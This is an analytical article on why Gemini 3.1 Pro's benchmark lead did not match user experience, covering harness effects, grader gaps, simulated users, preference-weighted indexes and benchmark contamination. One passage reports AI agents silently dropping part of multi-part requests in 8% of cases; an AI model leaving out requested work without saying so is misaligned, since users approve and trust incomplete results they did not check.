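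This is the best evidence that users who complained about long jobs were describing a real weakness relative to the Claude and GPT models. It also shows that the weakness was moderate, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the average model in the ranking and far better than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash (−9.2%). The combined score can't show whether Gemini's lower score came mainly from poor steering, trouble with tools or failing at more tasks.

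Arena later decided that two of the signals were flawed. The steerability score was based only on what happened after a correction, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit. Since 30 September, Arena has assessed every turn it can judge. On 12 October, it replaced the count of commands needed to recover from an error with the number of failures per command, because the old measure left out sessions with no errors. Gemini's June result used the old definitions and might have been different under the new ones.

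The scores also depend on which other models are in the ranking at the time. By 13 August, when there were 49 models, Arena (2026) listed Opus 4.6 at +6.89%, down from +8.1%. Many of the new competitors were stronger, so the drop doesn't mean Opus had become worse.

Signals based on users' reactions can still misrepresent the quality of the work. Arena found that when a request had several parts, agents dropped one of them without saying so in 8% of cases. A user who doesn't notice the missing part may press the approval button and thank the agent. Choosing the model at random prevents many unfair comparisons, but it doesn't ensure that users check the result.

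None of the five signals directly covers warmth or tone, the main concern of people who used Gemini for conversation or emotional support. Artificial Analysis has a separate personality benchmark, AA-PersonalityBench. Such a test can help describe how a model behaves, but people may disagree about whether the behaviour is an improvement, as early users of Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

### A blind trial of one's own

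Someone choosing between Gemini and a rival can run a small version of Arena with their own requests. They should collect the requests from real work before seeing any answers, then send each one to both models with the same instructions. A friend or a short program should remove the models' names and randomly decide which answer goes on the left. The user picks the better answer each time, with no ties allowed, and learns the names only at the end.

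The number of comparisons depends on how strong a preference the user wants to detect. Suppose they would really prefer one model 60% of the time. They want an 80% chance of detecting this, and if the models are equally good, they want no more than about a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a winner. The required number is:

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A model needs to win about 111 of the 194 comparisons, or 57%, for the user to conclude that they prefer it. The user should finish all 194 before counting, because checking every few answers and stopping when one model is ahead would produce many more false winners. If a fifth of the comparisons end in ties, the user needs about 243 requests to get 194 decisions.

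At five minutes per comparison, the trial would take about 16 hours. Aldo Cortesi tried Gemini for five hours, which would be enough for 60 comparisons at that pace. With 60 comparisons, a trial would detect a 60:40 preference only about a third of the time.

Detecting a 70:30 preference takes about 47 comparisons, while detecting a 55:45 preference takes about 783. One person would need more than 11,000 comparisons to detect the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 in Arena's text ratings.

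Running every long agentic job on both models is usually impractical. The user can instead toss a coin to choose the model for each new job, then record whether the result was usable and how long the job took, including repairs. This needs more data because each job tests only one model. Distinguishing a 70% success rate from a 60% one, with the same error limits, takes about 356 jobs with each model.

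## Why can a model lead the tests and still be less useful?

An accurate benchmark score can still be a poor predictor of how useful a model will be to a particular person. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. ARC-AGI-2, for example, is a good test of whether a model can work out unfamiliar visual rules, but a bad measure of general usefulness.

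A model can lead the tests and still be less useful even if its developer never trained it for them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best-supported explanation is that a leading index gave little weight to the office work the model did badly. Google's command-line tool also seems to have added less to the model than OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools added to theirs. Other explanations are plausible, but researchers have tested them mainly on other models.

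### Different tasks and weights

An index is a weighted average, so the same scores can produce opposite rankings with different weights. For example, an index might give most of its weight to science, puzzles and programming, while an office worker mostly needs help with documents and spreadsheets.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Index weight | Office worker's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90 | 80 | 30% | 10% |
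| Abstract puzzles | 80 | 65 | 30% | 0% |
| Programming | 75 | 75 | 30% | 30% |
| Documents and spreadsheets | 40 | 70 | 10% | 60% |
| **Average with the index's weights** | **77.5** | **73.0** | | |
| **Average with the worker's weights** | **55.5** | **72.5** | | |

Model A wins by 4.5 points on the index, but Model B wins by 17 points for the office worker. The worker's needs don't have to be so extreme. Model A leads by an average of 8.3 points on the first three kinds of task and trails by 30 on documents. If the first three share the remaining weight equally, the models tie when documents have weight w:

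(1 − w) × 8.3 = w × 30, so w ≈ 0.22

Model B is therefore the better choice for anyone who spends more than about 22% of their time on documents.

Gemini 3.1 Pro resembles Model A. Assuming GDPval-AA makes up a tenth of the Artificial Analysis index, raising its weight to about a third would put Sonnet 4.6 ahead of Gemini. This explains why people who wanted reports and slides were disappointed, but it explains less about programmers' complaints, because Gemini also did well on several programming tests.

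In benchmark results, the same models come surprisingly close to being best at everything, and if they were, different weights would hardly matter. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks and found median correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, both within and across categories. The median correlation between a benchmark and Epoch's overall index was 0.90, although the index is partly calculated from each benchmark's scores.

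But the size of a correlation depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose two tests each measure general ability plus a separate skill of their own. The correlation between them is:

(spread in general ability)² / [(spread in general ability)² + (spread in separate skill)²]

If a large group of old and new models has a spread of 10 points in general ability and 5 in each separate skill, the correlation between scores on any two skills is 100/125, or 0.8. Among a few leading models released in the same month, the spread in general ability might be only 2 points, which lowers the correlation to 4/29, or 0.14. An index can therefore be very good at separating new models from old ones but a poor guide to choosing between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6.

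Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025, examined the differences in models' benchmark scores that general ability doesn't explain. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, independent of the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

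The data covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. When a model had no score on a benchmark, Epoch estimated one from the five most similar models. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and had positive weights for every benchmark, so it looked like general ability. The second had positive weights for agentic tests, including OSWorld, a test of operating a computer. It had negative weights for two visual tests and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

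A colleague of the article's author looked at the second component and said, "it's Claude." The five models with the highest scores on it were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline statistically significant when Epoch compared it with random data, and the estimated scores add more uncertainty. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* later extended Epoch's single scale to four skill axes.

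Epoch treated the finding as slight evidence that developers must work on different abilities separately. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. By the same reasoning, Google could make Gemini much better at abstract puzzles without making it much better at spreadsheets.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out after this analysis, and its results only partly fit the pattern. It was better than Opus 4.6 at understanding images and much worse on MirrorCode, the software engineering benchmark. But it had no advantage on two mathematics tests in Epoch AI's profile of the model, scoring 60% to Opus's 66% on one and tying at 27% on the other.

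### Small failures in long jobs

A model that is better at the hard part of a job can still be worse at the whole job. Suppose the job has 30 routine steps, such as opening a file or making a small edit, and one hard step. Model C gets each routine step right 98% of the time and the hard step 80% of the time. Model D manages 99.5% and 65%. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the job, their chances of success are:

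Model C: 0.98³⁰ × 0.80 ≈ 44%

Model D: 0.995³⁰ × 0.65 ≈ 56%

A benchmark made only of hard steps would put C ahead by 15 points, but D finishes more jobs. D does better once a job has 14 or more routine steps. The difference in routine work would be easy to miss in a test, because in 100 routine steps C would make about two mistakes and D would usually make one or none.

The result depends heavily on whether the models can fix their mistakes. If both notice and fix half of their routine errors, C's chance of success rises to about 59% and D's to about 60%. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but a model that misunderstands the job at the start may get many later steps wrong for the same reason.

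Failed jobs can also take longer than successful ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weights models on 642 programming tasks, each in three harnesses. With the same model and harness, the typical failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the typical successful one. The failing agents kept working instead of giving up. A user may therefore remember a failure better than a success because it took longer.

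This explanation fits the reports from people who praised Gemini 3.1 Pro's ideas but complained about its edits, and the model's middling position in Agent Arena. Gemini's leads on APEX-Agents and in the test of repeated document edits are evidence against the explanation. Nobody has published the model's failure rate per routine step, which would show whether the explanation is correct.

### The product around the model

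People use an AI model through a product, and the product's software can raise or lower the model's performance. In Google's table, GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost 13 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in OpenAI's Codex than in the common harness, Terminus-2. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) also used the common harness and scored Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.4% and GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.0%, a difference of three tasks out of 89. A Codex subscriber could therefore get better results than someone using Gemini in Terminus-2, even though Gemini was slightly ahead when both models had the same tools.

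A harness affects the score by controlling what the model sees and does. It may cut off an error message in the output, or fill the context window with text the model doesn't need. Some harnesses also make the model check its work before stopping, while others let it stop without checking.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, compared scores on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores ranged from 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI to 80.2% in a harness called TongAgents. GPT-5.3-Codex's ranged from 64.7% to 78.4%, and Opus 4.6's from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in another harness. Scores varied by at least ten points for 14 of the 20 models with results in at least three harnesses.

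Gemini had the highest score of these three models when each ran in its best harness. It could evidently do much better at command-line work than it did in Google's product. But the leaderboard teams chose their own prompts and budgets, so the differences don't come only from the harness. TongAgents was also slow. It typically worked for 11.1 minutes per attempt and ran out of time on 21.1% of attempts, while another harness scored 74.8% with Gemini and typically took 6.5 minutes per attempt.

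Some of the variation came from faults in the benchmark. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which corrected 28 of the 89 tasks. In one faulty task, the instructions asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, but the tests required a different dialect. Other tasks allowed too few computing resources or depended on outside files that had changed. The largest improvement, 12.1%, was for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

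The Terminal-Bench team ran the corrected version itself, so its results allow a fairer comparison than the earlier public entries. The table shows every model that the team tested in both Terminus 2 and its developer's own product.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% (Claude Code) | +4.3 |
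| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% (Claude Code) | +3.6 |
| Claude 5 Fable | 80.4% | 83.1% (Claude Code) | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | −8.1 |

Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, all four OpenAI and Anthropic models did better in their developer's product, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained almost nothing from Gemini CLI. That was still an improvement on Gemini 3 Pro, which did worse in Gemini CLI.

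The older Gemini model also scored higher than 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that the older model was better, but it casts doubt on the nearly 12-point improvement that Google reported on version 2.0. It is also consistent with reports from users who noticed no change.

Harnesses don't always matter this much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributed 32% of the variation between success and failure to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness. These percentages make the effects look smaller than they are. If about half of the attempts succeeded, they would correspond to a typical spread in success rate of about eight percentage points between models and three between harnesses. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

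*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also found that no harness was consistently best, and that a harness that helped one model could hurt another. It cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A poor score may therefore reflect how testers connected the harness to the benchmark, which a customer would never notice.

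*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Developers may also test models in software that differs from what they sell. For its *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation* (2026), Google ran Gemini models on SWE-Bench Pro in an internal version of Antigravity.

The product built around Gemini 3.1 Pro partly explains why a Gemini CLI user could be less satisfied than a Codex subscriber, especially early on. It can't explain why Gemini trailed Claude and GPT models in Agent Arena, where every model had the same harness, or why some people who switched between Claude and Gemini inside Antigravity preferred Claude.

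### Settings and server load

Developers who chose a lower thinking level to get faster or cheaper answers were not using the configuration Google had tested. This could explain some of the disappointment, but few of the complaints mention the setting, so it is a weak explanation for the overall reaction.

Server overload is a better-documented problem. A company running a benchmark can wait for the servers to recover and repeat a failed request, so an outage need not affect the score. A user with a deadline may have to switch models. Failures affect long jobs most because these jobs need many requests. If 5% of requests fail at random, a job with 30 requests has only a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of avoiding every error. Good software saves many of these jobs by retrying failed requests, but the user still has to wait.

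The failures continued well after the launch. Capacity for the high setting ran out on 9 April, according to an error log in the Google forum thread *No capacity available for model gemini-3.1-pro-high on the server*. Users might have had to lower the thinking level to get an answer. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview API requests failing/timing-out*, one person wrote that 3.1 was "great - when it works", which they put at 10% of the time. Others complained that Google's status page showed no problem.

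*Gemini-3.1-pro-preview started failing on April 15, 2026 with 503/504* describes about two months of normal use in production, followed by requests that hung for several minutes and then failed. Server load can't explain complaints that the model answers normally and then edits the wrong line.

### What graders miss

Code can pass its tests even if nobody wants to maintain it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into main, the official version.

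METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, without knowing if a person or a model had written it, and gave their main reason for any they rejected.

Maintainers can disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's merge rate by this baseline, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would receive an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%.

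Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' scores from maintainers were 24 points lower on average than their benchmark scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the original problem.

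The models also differed in ways that the test scores didn't show. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker at code quality than the Anthropic models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many more of the failures were due only to code quality.

The models may be able to write acceptable code despite these results. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor normally would. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automatic checks. But a programmer who has to ask for several corrections will find the model less useful than its score suggests.

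Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seemed to be rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of them.

METR's study did not include a Gemini model, so this explanation is plausible for 3.1 Pro but unproven. Gemini and Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, but their code could still differ considerably in quality in ways the tests can't detect. Gemini also made more than twice as much unnecessary change as Opus when repairing short functions, which would give a maintainer more to read and more reasons to object.

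A similar problem affects ordinary conversation. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used people's follow-up messages to find out what they had wanted from the previous answer. For example, if someone asks for a meal plan and then writes that the ingredients must be cheap, low cost was one of their expectations. The study collected 34,876 such expectations from 12,000 conversations and checked how well six models' answers to the original requests met them.

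GPT-4o scored highest, but averaged only 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5. Many of the expectations were about whether the answer was practical or followed the request, which a check for factual correctness could miss. The score overstates how often people are dissatisfied, though, because the researchers chose conversations in which the first answer had left something out. All six models were also much older or smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study shows how a correct answer can disappoint someone, but not whether Gemini's correct answers do so more often than Claude's.

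### Simulated users

Many conversational benchmarks use a second AI model to play the user, because hiring people for thousands of conversations would be slow and expensive. In τ²-bench, this simulated user might be a customer with a broken phone connection. It gets private instructions describing the problem and what the customer knows, and the model being tested has to ask for the information it needs.

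The choice of simulated user can greatly change an agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent on 375 customer-service tasks with each of seven simulated users. The agent's mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across all tasks, and from 0.588 to 0.886 on the retail tasks alone.

One simulator, GPT-5.4-mini, produced the lowest score by a wide margin. Without it, the overall range would be 0.720 to 0.796, about half as wide. Each task also ran only once with each simulator, so chance accounts for some of the difference. Even so, a difference of several points exceeds many of the gaps between leading models.

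The simulators' most common mistake was giving information too early. They were supposed to wait until the agent asked, but one began a conversation by giving the customer's name and telephone number. Giving information early made little difference to the score, but it did make the task easier, because agents in successful conversations with these simulators made about one fewer tool call on average. An agent can therefore get credit for finding information that the simulated customer volunteered.

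Other mistakes were more serious. One simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did, and a few gave up on their goal too early. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user broke at least one of its instructions.

Jain and Sandhu measured whether the simulators followed their instructions, not whether they behaved like people. A real customer may be angry, misremember what happened or change the subject, and a simulator that follows its script perfectly may do none of these things. AI models also wrote the criteria and judged the conversations, with only a small manual check.

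In Google's own table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.8% on τ²-bench's retail tasks and Opus 4.6 scored 91.9%, a difference of about one task out of 114. Both scored 99.3% on telecoms. These results suggest that the two were equally good at customer service. But in XYEval, where simulated customers proposed a wrong solution, Gemini lost more than twice as much of its score as a later Claude model. τ²-bench may therefore overstate Gemini's ability because the simulated customers are too helpful. This is a good explanation for problems in customer service, but most complaints about Gemini came from programmers.

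### Choosing weights that predict preferences

If an index gives the wrong tasks too much weight, it may be possible to learn better weights from people's preferences. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to individual test questions, using the results of 4,364 models on 21,065 questions in subjects such as mathematics and science. A normal benchmark counts every question equally, but the paper's method, BenchAlign, gives each question its own weight.

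To choose the weights, the method looks at pairs of models for which it knows the preferred one. It calculates both models' weighted scores and then a penalty:

penalty = ln(1 + e^(−(preferred model's score − other model's score)))

The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred model leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. The program adjusts the weights to minimize the total penalty. Questions that preferred models tend to answer correctly gain weight, and questions that don't help predict preferences lose it.

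The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on larger, unseen ones. They measured the share of pairs in which the benchmark ranked the preferred model higher, where guessing would give 50%, and the rank correlation with the preferred order. The table shows the results for models with at least 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA are the programs that supplied the preferences.

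| Preference | Correct pairs, equal weights | Correct pairs, learned weights | Rank correlation, equal weights | Rank correlation, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 54.2% | 77.8% | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 48.0% | 62.0% | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 55.9% | 77.4% | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 56.7% | 74.6% | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The learned weights were clearly better than equal weights in all four cases. But for helpfulness as judged by GPT2, picking the most relevant of the 52 sets of questions worked just as well, with 62.1% of pairs correct. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the method needs a benchmark that already has some positive correlation with the preferences.

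The researchers scored the models' answers with reward models, programs trained to predict which answers people or another AI would prefer, instead of collecting preferences directly from users. BenchAlign may therefore have learned the reward models' biases as well as human preferences. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) takes a more direct approach, using regression to find the weights that best predict people's own satisfaction ratings, with a penalty that discourages very large weights.

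BenchAlign also needs a lot of data. It worked well with about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Reducing the number of questions was easier than reducing the number of models, and a selected set of 1,500 questions worked about as well as the full set. A group of only 20 models could be enough, but the researchers found the best groups by testing many, and they found no reliable way to choose one in advance.

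These methods could have helped with the part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reception caused by an index's unsuitable weights. They would have needed preferences from the right people, since an office worker and a physicist want different things. They would also have needed agentic tasks in the harnesses people use. BenchAlign learned from questions and answers, and no weighting of those could predict that Gemini would get stuck in a loop while editing a file.

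## Was Gemini 3.1 Pro trained to do well on the tests?

Gemini 3.1 Pro had probably seen ARC puzzles during training, and practice on similar ones may account for part of its score on ARC-AGI-2, though nobody outside Google knows how much. It had probably also seen some answers to a popular programming benchmark, as its rivals had. There is no evidence that Google picked the version of the model with the best scores. Google may have put extra effort into the skills the benchmarks measure, but that is a guess. The model also led tests with new or unpublished questions, so training for the tests can't explain all of its success.

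Many people suspected otherwise. One reader of Mowshowitz's review called the Gemini models "a perfect example of how benchmarks don't reflect real world usage".

### Four meanings of benchmaxxing

Benchmaxxing is industry slang for optimising a model for benchmark scores at the expense of usefulness. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A benchmark of 500 bugs is useful because a model that fixes most of them will usually fix most other bugs too. People who accuse a company of benchmaxxing may mean any of four practices, each of which makes benchmark scores a less reliable guide to how a model performs on other tasks.

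One is contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in the training data. Suppose a model could fix 70% of the bugs in a 500-task benchmark without having seen the fixes, but has memorized the published fixes for 50 of them. It will fix about 15 more than it otherwise would, which adds three points to its score without making it any better at fixing a customer's bug.

A developer can also train a model on many tasks that resemble the test. This teaches a real but possibly very narrow skill. ARC Prize (2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, which scored 45% on the original version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It has only 7 million parameters, far too few for a useful chatbot. The winners of that year's ARC contest reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a 4-billion-parameter model, partly by training it on artificial puzzles they generated. Gemini 3 Pro,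 a general-purpose model, scored 31%.

Another practice is to test many versions of a model and publish the best result. If 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a typical random error of 6 points, the highest will be about 12 points too high by luck alone. The winning version may also have a real advantage that matters only on the test, such as a chatty style that voters like.

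Finally, a developer may work hardest on whatever the benchmarks measure. The gains are real, but other abilities get less attention. This is the least dishonest of the four practices and the hardest to detect.

### Signs of ARC puzzles in the training data

An ARC puzzle normally reaches a language model as rows of digits, each standing for a colour. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the colours. The model still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. A model guessing at random among the ten colours would get both right about once in 90 attempts.

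ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model. It believed that AI models were overfitting to the first two ARC tests, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", and did not know how much this raised their scores. Overfitting means learning features specific to the training examples at the expense of rules that work elsewhere. ARC Prize repeated its belief that models were overfitting in its April 2026 report, *ARC-AGI-3*, with the same Gemini example.

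The colour code is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, but weak evidence that Google deliberately trained it for the test. Anyone can download the public puzzles, and a model could learn the code from web pages that discuss them. The example also comes from Deep Think before its February update. Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model had probably learned the code too, but the foundation has not published a similar example from it.

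Google's release post described ARC-AGI-2 as a test of "entirely new logic patterns" and called the result a "verified score". The ARC Prize Foundation verified the score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports top scores only on its semi-private and private sets, to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set and has to send those puzzles through the developer's own service, so it accepts a small risk that they will leak. It guards the private set, which it uses for its contest, more closely.

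Keeping puzzles unpublished protects the test against memorised answers, but not against practice on thousands of similar puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for every private one, which gives developers plenty of examples to imitate. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this. A model writes new puzzles and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of the rules a hidden puzzle might use. A model trained this way might have practised the logic behind the semi-private puzzles without having seen the puzzles themselves.

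### Replacing the digits with symbols

A model that has learned to reason about shapes should do equally well whether a green cell appears as a 3 or as some other character. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same puzzles in two forms, one with digits and one with each digit replaced by a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1.

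GPT-5.2 solved substantially fewer puzzles in the symbol version, in both runs on each of the public sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues concluded that training on ARC tasks had made the model depend on the usual digits, though they call the experiment preliminary. Another possible explanation is that rows of punctuation are harder for a language model to read than rows of digits, even in a task it has never practised. A good control would make the same substitution in an unrelated task that uses grids of digits.

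The experiment did not include any Gemini 3 model, but the researchers' main study, on an easier set of ARC-like puzzles, included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the colour's code number, and remove the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

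About 27% of Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, the same share as for OpenAI's o3, compared with about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. However, the people saw coloured pictures, so they had no code numbers to misuse. These results show that a Gemini model could get ARC-like puzzles right for the wrong reasons, but it is unknown whether Gemini 3.1 Pro did so.

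### A suspiciously large improvement?

Gemini 3.1 Pro improved much more on ARC-AGI-2 than on other tests. One way to compare the gains is by the share of Gemini 3 Pro's missed tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro would have to solve to reach its score.

| Benchmark | Missed by Gemini 3 Pro | Missed by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 68.9% | 22.9% | 67% |
| MCP Atlas | 45.9% | 30.8% | 33% |
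| GPQA Diamond | 8.1% | 5.7% | 30% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 56.7% | 45.8% | 19% |
| APEX-Agents | 81.6% | 66.5% | 19% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 23.8% | 19.4% | 18% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 62.5% | 55.6% | 11% |

Longer reasoning can raise an ARC score without any new training. For example, the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% with software that made it check and revise its answers, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost only $0.96 per puzzle, at the same price per token as Gemini 3 Pro, so most of its gain must have come from improvements to the model rather than longer reasoning.

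Training on ARC-like puzzles would produce this kind of improvement, but so might better general reasoning, if many of the puzzles had been only slightly too hard for the old model. Anthropic's models improved almost as quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% in February, missing half as many puzzles. Either both companies trained their models on such puzzles or the test was becoming easier for all the leading models, and the table can't show which.

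Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly on GDPval-AA, a well-known benchmark of office work, and Google published the result itself. This is another reason to doubt that Google worked only on what was measured. Google may have cared more about reasoning than about office work, or may have found office work harder to improve. It has not disclosed the sources of the model's training data or the goals of its training, which would help settle the question.

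### The score below 1% on ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. At least two people beat each game on their first attempt.

The Decoder reported at the launch that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the AI models tested, at 0.37%. By April, its score was 0.40%, behind Opus 4.6 at 0.50% and ahead of GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. A new scoring rule probably caused the small changes. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation had begun comparing models with the median human player on each level instead of the second-best.

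A fall from 77.1% to 0.40% seems to show that the earlier score meant nothing. But the two percentages measure different things. ARC-AGI-3 gives credit for efficiency as well as success:

level score = (human's number of actions / model's number of actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the typical successful player takes 10 gets 1% for that level. The maximum for a level is slightly above 100%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, completing only the first at human efficiency earns 1/15, or 6.7%, of the game's points. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the games. A model that completed the first level of three games at human efficiency and failed everything else would score about 0.36%.

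This is still very poor, but Gemini's rivals did equally badly. Opus 4.6 also fell from nearly 70% on the old test to almost nothing on the new one. ARC-AGI-3 therefore gives no reason to think that Gemini was more overfitted than Claude. The new games also require exploration, memory and planning, so a model might fail them even if it had solved the old puzzles by reasoning.

Gemini did much better when the games were in text. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark where models must discover the rules of games, includes a side experiment with five new games whose logic closely follows that of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. In the new games, the player sees short strings of characters instead of large grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five. This suggests that the visual format caused much of the trouble, and that Gemini could work out unfamiliar rules by trial and error. It doesn't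 show that Gemini could have beaten the official test, because the public games are easier than the private ones.

The harness also greatly affects scores on these games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, scored 62.7% when it had to keep its own notes and 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score comes from a basic harness with no tools, and a better harness might have raised it.

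*ARC-AGI-3* also describes a high score that did not transfer between games. Researchers built a harness for Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further game Opus scored 0% with or without it. To make this kind of preparation less useful, the foundation published only 25 games and made the 110 private ones different, a protection that ARC-AGI-2 lacked.

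### Leaked answers to programming tasks

The evidence of contamination is strongest for SWE-bench Verified. Many developers train their models on the public projects its tasks come from, including the bug fixes. Four days after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

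OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about the tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to question each model. Other AI judges looked for details that the tested model had supplied itself, and checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. People then reviewed the clearest cases. All three models could reproduce a bug fix or specific details of a problem.

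In OpenAI's Gemini example, the task was to fix a bug that let usernames end with a line break. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description of the bug, the corrected line of code and its exact position in the file.

OpenAI did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a smaller model in the same family was trained on some of the tasks, so it would be surprising if Gemini 3.1 Pro was trained on none of them. OpenAI competes with Google, but it ran the same test on its own model and described that model's failures first.

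High scores on the benchmark are also suspicious because some of its tasks are faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its older o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests, for example, required a function name that the instructions never mentioned. If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.6% corresponds to 403 tasks, so it must have solved either 96% of the other 418 or some of the faulty ones. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning showed that it remembered the project's release notes.

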